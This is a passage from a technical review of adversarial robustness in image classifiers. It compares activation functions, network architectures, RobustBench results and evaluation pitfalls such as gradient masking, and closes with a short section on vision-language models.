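| VGG-16, PGD | 43.1% | 41.5% | 51.0% | 51.3% |

SiLU leads in all four rows without extra data. With extra data, it loses 1.8 to 5.7 points relative to ReLU in every row and falls behind ReLU in three.

Extra data can't be the whole explanation, because it slightly increased SiLU's lead in the tests by Gowal and colleagues. Dai and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 images from the same collection of web photographs that Gowal's team used. It scored 54.8% with SiLU and 55.5% with ReLU. SiLU thus trailed by 0.7 points, but it led by 1.1 in Gowal's study, which used the same architecture, similar data and the same basic training method. The remaining differences between the studies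 are in details such as the learning-rate schedule and batch size.

Dai and colleagues trained each network once and chose the stopping point by robust accuracy on the test set, so the smallest gaps in their table may be due to chance, but a drop from 59.27% to 55.10% is much too large to be explained that way.

They also tested x · sigmoid(ax), where the whole network shares one learned value of a. This function is SiLU when a = 1 and approaches ReLU as a grows. The learned version beat ReLU by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in all 14 of their AutoAttack comparisons, which covered three datasets, two norms and several sources of extra data. Any single gain could be due to chance, but gains in all 14 comparisons are hard to attribute to it. The function moved closer to ReLU during training, so SiLU seems to curve too gradually for most of these networks.

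Dai and colleagues also found that, in networks without adversarial training, functions with positive outputs for negative inputs withstood a four-step PGD attack and a short run of Square Attack better than ReLU did. They chose weak attacks on purpose because strong ones break all such networks, so the finding doesn't extend to strong attacks. They then gave adversarially trained networks a second learnable parameter that controls these positive outputs, with a penalty to keep it small, and the parameter went to zero.

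### Curvature and overfitting

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) compared activation functions by their effect on robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD and tested them with 20-step PGD and five restarts. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation images.

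| Function | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

SiLU almost removes the overfitting, but it does so by lowering accuracy on the training images. The gap between training and test accuracy is 7 points with SiLU and 33 with ReLU. SiLU's test accuracy is no better than ReLU's, and with early stopping it is 1.65 points lower.

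On CIFAR-100 the choice of checkpoint matters even more. At the end of training, SiLU scores 24.29% and ReLU 18.81%, but at their best checkpoints SiLU scores 25.82% and ReLU 25.91%. Comparing only the final checkpoints would therefore suggest that SiLU adds more than 5 points, but a ReLU network can gain at least that much through early stopping.

Smoothness isn't necessary for this effect. LeakyReLU has a kink at zero but gives negative inputs a small slope instead of none. When that slope was 0.5, the gap between training and test images was 4 points. Singla and colleagues conclude that the change in slope matters, whether it is sudden or gradual. A smooth function with higher curvature, x · tanh(x), overfitted more than ReLU. However, its shape is closer to |x| than to ReLU, so curvature is not the only difference.

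The largest second derivative of x · sigmoid(ax) is a/2, so raising a increases the function's curvature. As a rose from 0.5 to 10, robust accuracy at the end of training went from 47.00% to 89.20% on the training images and from 45.24% to 50.63% on the test images. Higher curvature therefore improved test accuracy but also widened the gap between training and test accuracy. With early stopping, a = 10 scored 0.33 points higher than ReLU, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with one run each. The tests used only PGD with cross-entropy, and functions this close might also rank differently under AutoAttack.

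### Weight decay and the scale of the inputs

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that earlier comparisons depended on the training settings. They chose the best of three weight decay values for each function, then trained networks of many sizes on three datasets and repeated each experiment with different seeds. With a basic 100-epoch recipe, ReLU did at least as well as the smooth functions in most cases. With a 400-epoch recipe that also averaged the weights over time, SiLU did better on CIFAR-10.

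Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions work well only if the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation are exempt from weight decay. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in these networks, standardises the values in each channel and then applies the scale and shift. Many training programs apply weight decay to these two parameters along with all the others.

The shapes of the functions may explain this. Weight decay pulls the learned scale towards zero, so the inputs to the activation function cluster near zero. SiLU is almost a straight line there, with a slope of about one half, and a network of nearly linear units fits the data poorly. ReLU avoids this problem because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any positive c. Shrinking its inputs leaves it just as nonlinear, and the next layer can scale its outputs back up.

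This would fit SiLU's poor training accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests by Xie and colleagues, and the finding by Pang and colleagues that several activation functions did badly at a weight decay of 0.0005. But it doesn't explain why SiLU was still the best function in the tests by Gowal and colleagues, who used the same weight decay.

### A peak at intermediate curvature

The most systematic study is *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026). It uses a family of activation functions with an adjustable parameter a. The first is the softplus that Xie's team used, (1/a) · log(1 + e^(ax)). Each of the next two is x times the derivative of the previous one. The derivative of the softplus is sigmoid(ax), so the second function is x · sigmoid(ax). The largest second derivatives of the three functions are a/4, a/2 and a.

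Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with stronger data augmentation, and varied a from 1 to 50 for each function. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255. The three functions gave different curves when plotted against a, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. All three peaked when that derivative was between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range with two other training methods, with a WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100.

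| Function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Softplus family, a = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| x · sigmoid(ax), a = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third member, a = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

Each setting was trained only once because of the cost. If the runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, as in other studies of adversarial training, the best of 50 equally good settings would look about 0.6 points better than it is by chance. That is far less than the 3.4-point lead over ReLU, but it is enough to make the exact position of the peak uncertain. The differences between the three members at a curvature of 7 are not meaningful.

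Unequal tuning is a more serious objection. Each new function was tried with 50 parameter settings, whereas ReLU has no such parameter and was trained with the original method's settings. In tests by Pang and colleagues, changing the weight decay alone made a difference of more than 5 points, so ReLU should have had as many trials with other weight decays and learning rates.

The preferred curvature range may not apply to ImageNet either. When Xie and colleagues used one-step training, the strongest of the smooth functions was SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, and the weakest was the sharper softplus, with a curvature of 2.5. Their function that outputs zero for negative inputs beat the softplus by 1.6 points, even though its curvature was 400 at the start of training.

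### Does curvature limit what a network can express?

Yu and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Too little curvature leaves the network nearly linear, which limits its expressive power. Too much curvature makes the training loss change sharply as the weights change, and other researchers have linked such sharp minima to poor results on new images.

The first half of this explanation runs into a simple identity:

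x · sigmoid(ax) = SiLU(ax) / a

A network can therefore get the effect of any a from plain SiLU by multiplying the weights and biases before the activation by a and dividing the weights after it by a. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 2 through a weight of 0.05, so that x = 0.1, and its output has a weight of 3. With a = 14, the neuron contributes 3 · 0.1 · sigmoid(1.4) = 0.241. With plain SiLU, an incoming weight of 0.7 gives x = 1.4, and an outgoing weight of 3/14 gives the same contribution, (3/14) · 1.4 · sigmoid(1.4) = 0.241.

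In a network with batch normalisation, the learned scale and shift can absorb the first factor, and the next layer's weights can absorb the second. This also works with skip connections, which carry values past a block of layers, as long as every activation uses the same a, because all the values they carry then grow by the same factor. The same identity holds for the other two members of the family.

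SiLU networks and networks with a = 14 can therefore represent exactly the same functions. Two networks that compute the same function have the same output and pixel gradients for every image, so any attack works equally well on both. The rise in robust accuracy from 48.08% at a = 1 to 54.79% at a = 14 must come from how training proceeds.

The correspondence extends to training. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a SiLU network would pass through the same sequence of functions as one with a = 14 if the developer adjusted its initial parameters, learning rates and weight decay to match. Parameters whose initial values are multiplied by 14 would need a learning rate 14² = 196 times as high and a weight decay 196 times as low, and those divided by 14 would need the opposite changes.

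This agrees with the sensitivity to weight decay that Huang and colleagues observed. It also casts doubt on Dai and colleagues' explanation that their gains come partly from the extra expressive power of a learnable parameter *a*. On the WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic data, learning *a* raised robust accuracy from 55.10% to 60.37%, although the identity shows that it did not let the network represent any new functions.

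Yu and colleagues have evidence that networks with low curvature are less capable in practice. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell as the curvature dropped below 4. But accuracy would also fall if these networks could represent a better solution and training failed to find it.

For the second half of the explanation, they derive how sharply the loss depends on each weight. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, with input x, incoming weight w, outgoing weight v, output f, target y and activation σ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w is

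(v · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · v · σ″(z) · x²

where z is the neuron's total input. The activation's second derivative appears in the second term, so a higher curvature can sharpen the loss. Yu and colleagues then measured the average size of such derivatives in trained networks and found the lowest values at curvatures between 4 and 10, the range where robust accuracy peaked.

Rescaling weakens this evidence too. If w is 14 times as large and the network computes the same function, the second derivative with respect to w is 1/196 as large. The measure therefore depends partly on how a network divides its scale between layers, which doesn't affect robustness. The formula also gives no obvious reason for the loss to become sharper again below a curvature of 4. The measurements come from ordinarily trained networks, so they don't show that the adversarially trained networks had flatter minima.

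None of this undermines the measured peak, which may be useful whatever its cause. One could test the cause directly by training plain SiLU networks with the rescaled starting point alone, then adding the matching learning rates and weight decay one at a time to see which change recovers the missing 6.7 points.

The identity doesn't apply to the comparison with ReLU, because no finite a turns SiLU into ReLU. The smooth functions might have an advantage over ReLU that the training settings don't explain.

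### A comparison based on one-step attacks

In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion and recommend ReLU as the best choice overall. They make exceptions for CELU when training uses strong PGD images, and for TELU, another smooth function, when the learning rate varies. They compared ReLU with ten other functions, using three kinds of adversarial training images and two learning-rate schedules, for 66 results in all. Most of the alternatives could beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but not both.

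Dang and colleagues ranked the functions by accuracy under one-step FGSM, which can overstate robust accuracy by more than 10 points. The 67.96% they report for their best CIFAR-10 network is therefore weak evidence of its true robustness. A one-step attack may also favour ReLU in particular. In the test by Xie's team, such an attack was weaker when it used ReLU's own slope than when it used a smooth one, though only by 0.7 points on the adversarially trained network.

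Dang and colleagues also add a little random noise to the test images to disrupt the attack, and FGSM doesn't average its gradient over this noise. Their ranking may be right, but confirming it would require a new test with AutoAttack's version for randomized networks.

### Which differences hold up

Smooth functions that bend more sharply than SiLU have the best-supported gains under strong attacks. Two groups found these gains independently with AutoAttack. Dai and colleagues learned the parameter a and gained 0.6 to 2.6 points over ReLU, while Yu and colleagues searched for it and gained 3.4. Neither group repeated its training runs, and the 3.4-point gain probably includes some benefit from extra tuning. A gain of 1 to 2 points is a reasonable expectation for small images.

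Whether SiLU outperforms ReLU depends on the amount of data, the length of training, the treatment of weight decay and the choice of checkpoint. A stronger attack can't settle disagreements caused by these differences. The 9-point gain on ImageNet is probably real for networks trained with one-step PGD, but only a test could show whether ten-step training gives a gain of that size.

ReLU is the safer default for a developer who can't run a hyperparameter search, because its shape doesn't depend on the scale of its inputs. A developer who can run one should try x · sigmoid(ax) with a between about 8 and 20, exempt the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay, and give ReLU the same number of trials.

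## Comparing architectures

Changing a network's architecture usually also changes its size, the computation it needs and the training settings that suit it, so architectures are harder to compare fairly than activation functions. In the best-controlled study, redesigning a residual network added about 3 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extra training images and better training methods have raised the robust accuracy of one unchanged architecture by more than 13 points.

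### Depth and width in residual networks

A residual network is a chain of blocks that each add a correction F(x) to their input x. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 of these networks to find which designs are most robust. Their networks have three stages, and the image's resolution halves at the start of the second and third. The number of blocks sets a stage's depth, and a widening factor sets its number of channels. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has four blocks in each stage, 28 layers in total, and a widening factor of 10.

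Huang and colleagues first tried 343 ways of distributing depth over the three stages and 512 ways of distributing width. Neither total depth nor total width correlated much with robust accuracy, but their distribution mattered. The most robust networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and that stage was the narrowest.

They then traded depth against width at a fixed number of arithmetic operations, using the ratio

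r = total blocks / (total blocks + total of the widening factors)

Robust accuracy rose until r, the number of blocks divided by the sum of the blocks and the widening factors, reached about 0.7, and then fell quickly. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its ratio is 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. The much larger WideResNet-70-16 has a ratio of 0.41. The standard networks are therefore wider and shallower than this study recommends. The value 0.7 applies only to this family, because it depends on how many channels one unit of widening adds.

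### Block design

The standard WideResNet block has two convolutions, each of which computes a pixel's new values from a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, applies one such convolution and then expands the channels again. Huang and colleagues added three features to the bottleneck block, one after another. The table gives robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with the margin loss, for networks of 262 to 270 million parameters.

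| Block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| With channels split into parallel groups | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| With groups that also feed into one another | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 57.78% | 29.91% |

Squeeze-and-excitation multiplies each channel by a factor s between 0 and 1, which it computes from the whole image. This usually helps in ordinary training, but here the standard form lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much. Their residual version adds the original channel back, so the factor becomes 1 + s. This keeps every factor between 1 and 2, so no channel can disappear or be scaled more than twice as much as another. In a separate test, this version raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, depending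 on the size of the module.

The RobustResNet family combines the new block with the new proportions. The next table compares it with WideResNets that use a similar amount of computation, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255. All networks were trained the same way, with TRADES for 100 epochs, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Operations per image | WideResNet | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet | Robust accuracy |
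|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 28-10, 36.5M parameters | 51.66% | A1, 19.2M parameters | 54.42% |
| 10 billion | 34-12, 66.5M | 51.97% | A2, 39.0M | 55.49% |
| 19 billion | 46-14, 128M | 52.63% | A3, 75.9M | 55.84% |
| 39 billion | 70-16, 267M | 52.80% | A4, 147M | 56.29% |

The redesign adds 2.8 to 3.5 points at each level of compute, while making the WideResNet seven times larger adds only 1.1. The redesigned networks also gained 1.5 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100, so their advantage isn't only due to Huang and colleagues choosing the proportions from CIFAR-10 results, which could favour the networks on that dataset.

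Training settings could explain part of the redesigned networks' advantage. Huang and colleagues used a TRADES weight of 6 for every network, although Wu and colleagues had found that wide networks need a larger one. The TRADES weight can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage grew to between 5 and 7 points under the margin-loss attack when Huang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training, which has no such weight. Weight decay is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.0002 for every network, and raising it to 0.0005 added 3.5 points in tests by Pang and colleagues. That is as much as the redesign adds, so the comparison needs repeating with the best weight decay for each network.

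The strength of the attack also matters when architectures have similar scores. Huang and colleagues compared WideResNet-28-10 with AdvRush and RACL, two architectures that other researchers had found by automated search. The three scored within 0.12 points of one another under the margin-loss attack. Under AutoAttack, AdvRush scored 1.2 points higher than WideResNet-28-10, and RACL scored 0.3 points lower.

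### Networks with more parameters than they need

A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. Earlier studies disagreed about whether over-parameterisation makes networks more or less robust, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks caused the disagreement. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths. They attacked 1,000 test images per network with PGD over a range of epsilons, and then with AutoAttack.

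For all three architectures, the wider networks made fewer errors under both attacks. Gupta and colleagues also ran the six automatic checks by Pintor and colleagues, none of which detected a failure, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the result.

However, the study used only ordinary training, which gives CIFAR-10 networks almost no robustness at an epsilon of 8/255, so the benefit of width appears only at smaller changes. The result also doesn't fully settle the earlier disagreement, because some of the work that Gupta and colleagues cite against large networks measured other things, such as reliance on misleading features like the background.

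The finding could be consistent with the weak correlation Huang and colleagues observed. Their networks had 5 million to 270 million parameters and were trained on 50,000 images, so probably none was too small to fit the data. Robustness may improve until a network is large enough for its task, then level off unless the training data also grows.

### What decides the RobustBench ranking

Results on RobustBench support this explanation. Each row of the table compares two sizes of WideResNet from one research team, trained with the same added images. The first two rows are from Huang and colleagues' paper, and the rest are from RobustBench.

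| Added training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic recipe | 51.66% | 52.80% | 1.1 |
| None, stronger data augmentation | 57.50% | 60.07% | 2.6 |
| 1 million synthetic | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 |
| 500,000 real | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| 100 million synthetic | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 |

A larger network helps two to three times as much when the training data is more varied. Data still matters more than size, since the smaller network trained with a million synthetic images outperforms the larger one trained with none.

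As of April 2026, the top ten CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all used at least 20 million synthetic images, and all were WideResNets or contained one. RobustBench doesn't list parameter counts, but the depth and width in a WideResNet's name determine them.

| Entry | Parameters | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366M | 300M | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79M | 300M | 71.59% |
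| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50M | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10, best of this size | 36.5M | 20M | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16, best without added images | 267M | 0 | 57.61% |

The first two rows come from the same study, in which a network with 4.6 times as many parameters scored 2.1 points higher. The 79-million-parameter network also beats the WideResNet-70-16 in the third row, which is more than three times as large but was trained on a sixth as many synthetic images.

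The two WideResNet-70-16 entries differ by 13.1 points. The gap to a 2020 version without added images is 13.6 points. Improvements in training methods account for part of both gaps. The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number, since 50 million from a newer generator gave a score 4.6 points higher than 100 million from an older one.

Block design makes little difference among the highest-scoring entries. RaWideResNet-70-16, a redesigned network trained with 50 million synthetic images, scores 71.07%, which is 0.38 points above the ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained with as many images. This gap is small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues' WideResNet-A4 scores 65.79% with real extra data, about the same as the WideResNet-70-16 in the table above. The advantage of a better design may therefore shrink as data increases, although these entries come from different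 teams that used different training recipes.

Pre-training on another dataset has had less effect on this ranking than adding extra images. A 2019 entry that relies on pre-training scores 54.92%, compared with 59.53% for the Carmon network, which has the same architecture and uses 500,000 extra images.

Training compute rises along with data and model size, so the ranking doesn't show their separate effects. According to Habibi and colleagues, training the leading network took 1.43 · 10²¹ operations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an l-infinity robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with one billion parameters, trained on a dataset of one billion images. That result is strong evidence that scale improves robustness, but it is of little use for comparing architectures.

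### Components that only appear to help

Three high-ranking RobustBench entries show how a new component can make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. They use MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network by removing small variations of its internal features around their mean. This also blocks part of the gradient, so RobustBench lists a second score for them from Auto-PGD, with a substitute gradient for the new component.

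| Original network | Original score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The last row comes from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100. In all three cases, the modified network scores 1 to 2 points higher than the original under AutoAttack but lower under the stronger attack. The 75.28% that *VanillaBench* gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 network is one of these AutoAttack scores, so 73.71% is the better figure for the current leader.

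A larger correction applies to an entry that adds a neural ODE block to a published WideResNet-70-16. The block passes the network's features through a simulated dynamical system. The entry's robust accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it falls to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%, when the evaluation also includes images that Auto-PGD made against the original network.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

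A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, so information spreads across the image gradually over many layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all the patches, starting in the first layer. Most early ImageNet comparisons between convolutional networks and ViTs used models that also differed in how they were trained.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein removed much of this difference by training both kinds of network with the same adversarial scheme. They compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, at an epsilon of 4/255 and plotted robust accuracy against parameter count for networks of roughly 20 to 110 million parameters. In both designs, they also used a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. ConvNeXt was more robust to l-infinity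 attacks at comparable sizes, while the ViTs were more robust to types of perturbation not used in training.

The plot also includes earlier networks such as ResNet-50, XCiT and Swin, whose developers used other training recipes. Only the networks trained with the shared recipe allow a fair comparison of architectures.

Transformers long trailed convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The best transformer in the April 2026 ranking, XCiT-L12, scores 57.58% even with extra data. But *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reports 74.97% at 8/255 for a ViT trained with images from a diffusion model, 1.3 points above the leading WideResNet. Its networks split each CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, whereas the 16-by-16 patches common on ImageNet would produce only four.

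This result shows that transformers can be among the most robust models on small images. The ViT and the WideResNet had different training recipes, though, so the result doesn't establish that attention is better than convolution.

### Differential attention

Attention computes a table of weights A, which determines how much each patch draws on the others, and multiplies it by the patches' contents V. Differential attention computes two such tables and subtracts one from the other:

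output = (A₁ − λ·A₂) · V

Differential attention subtracts one table of attention weights, multiplied by a factor λ, from another. This should cancel weight that both tables place on irrelevant patches. λ usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* that the same subtraction makes the network easier to attack.

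Their argument concerns how fast each table changes as the image changes. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tables and θ is the angle between them, the gradient of the difference has the squared length

‖g₁‖² + λ²·‖g₂‖² − 2λ·‖g₁‖·‖g₂‖·cos θ

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and λ is 0.8. If they point the same way, the difference has a gradient of length 0.2, and the effects of small changes to the image mostly cancel out. If they point in opposite directions, the length is 1.8. Takahashi and colleagues call this negative gradient alignment and argue that training encourages it, because the two tables have to respond differently to the same regions. The gradient also grows when the two are at right angles, to a length of 1.28.

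Small ViTs with and without differential attention were tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with ordinary training. With a single attention layer, PGD succeeded more often against the differential version, and the gradients of its two attention maps pointed in opposing directions most of the time. On CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of only 1/255, the attack changed 85% of the predictions when λ, the weight on the subtracted map, started at 0.8, compared with 41% when it started at 0.5 and 42% at 0.95. The formula doesn't predict the drop at 0.95, since a larger λ should amplify opposing gradients more.

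As Takahashi and colleagues increased the number of differential layers to as many as 12, PGD and AutoAttack both succeeded less often at a perturbation size of 1/255, and the deeper networks became more robust than ordinary ViTs. At 4/255, both attacks succeeded against nearly all networks. Auto-PGD ran only as part of AutoAttack, so it has no separate score.

Takahashi and colleagues explain the crossover by saying that each layer multiplies a disturbance by an average factor, a for differential attention and b for ordinary attention. After D layers the factors are a^D and b^D, which they claim become equal at some depth. But if a and b are constant, this happens only if a = b, and then the factors are equal at every depth. A crossover requires a or b to change with depth, which the theory doesn't explain.

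Another of their experiments conflicts with the expectation that depth protects most at small epsilon. With four layers on Tiny ImageNet, PGD at an epsilon of 1/255 succeeded against 28.2% of images with differential attention and 23.1% without it. At 4/255, it succeeded against 63.2% with differential attention and 64.9% without it.

Takahashi and colleagues also trained a differential network adversarially at 1/255, which cut PGD's success rate from 85.0% to 43.0%, but they report no ordinary ViT trained the same way. The effect of differential attention on adversarially trained networks is therefore unknown, though it seems to make shallow, undefended ones more fragile.

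### A robust network without adversarial training?

Habibi and colleagues claim that architecture and pre-training alone make their network highly robust. The network replaces ordinary neurons with oscillators. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 that rotates at its own learned rate while its neighbours and the input image pull it towards other directions. Habibi and colleagues expect this coupling to stop a disturbance in a few oscillators from growing. The network updates the arrows three times in each of three units, starting from random directions.

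The network trains in two phases of 400 epochs each. In the first, it learns without labels to predict its internal representation of one altered version of an image from its representation of another. In the second, it learns to classify. It never trains on adversarial examples, and its training takes 358 times fewer operations than the leading RobustBench network's.

The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 76.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five trained networks. On CIFAR-100 it is 50.44%. Both figures would top the RobustBench rankings, so the evaluation deserves careful checking.

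| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's random version, 20 gradients per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 gradients per step | 76.10% |
| PGD images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |
| Full AutoAttack on a version without randomness | Not reported |
| PGD with a step of 2ε | Not reported |
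| Epsilon raised towards the full pixel range | Not reported |
| Share of gradient entries that are zero | Not reported |

Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks, as expected. The same attack code reduces an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.31%, so the code isn't simply broken.

The transfer attack should also do worse, but it lowers accuracy 6 points further than AutoAttack's random version does. It is also stronger than direct PGD under the l2 norm, where accuracy is 78.52% against the transfer attack and 82.11% against direct PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the score further. Their results show that the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the top of the ranking.

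The paper's ablation suggests that the problem lies in the pre-training phase. Without it, the oscillator network scores lower under the direct attack (64.98%) than under transfer (67.05%), as is normal. Pre-training adds 11.7 points under the direct attack but only 3.5 under transfer, so much of its apparent benefit may come from making the gradients less useful to the attacker.

The robustness also nearly disappears when the arrows have four dimensions instead of two. Clean accuracy rises to 92.06%, but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. In a table of further experiments, two networks with identical listed settings score 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the method sometimes fails badly or some unlisted setting matters a great deal.

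A version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%, so the randomness doesn't explain the network's resistance to the attack. That version would allow a much better test, because an evaluator could run the full AutoAttack on it, including targeted Auto-PGD and FAB. Attacks transferred from a second oscillator network would probably also work better than attacks transferred from a ResNet-50, since the two oscillator networks would have more in common. Until someone runs these attacks, the network shouldn't be ranked against adversarially trained ones.

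### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text, so there is no fixed list of classes and often more than one acceptable answer. An attack that changes "sofa" to "couch", for example, may not have made the answer wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) therefore measures how far untargeted PGD on the image lowers the average score of two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, on VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs. Llama scored lower on unaltered images but lost less under attack, especially at larger epsilons. Because it started lower, its smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean it gave more correct answers under attack, so such studies should report scores on both unaltered and attacked images. The standard AutoAttack doesn't apply directly, because DLR and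 FAB need one logit per class. Auto-PGD's step-size schedule would still work with any differentiable loss on the text, but the evaluator has to choose that loss and decide what counts as a wrong answer.
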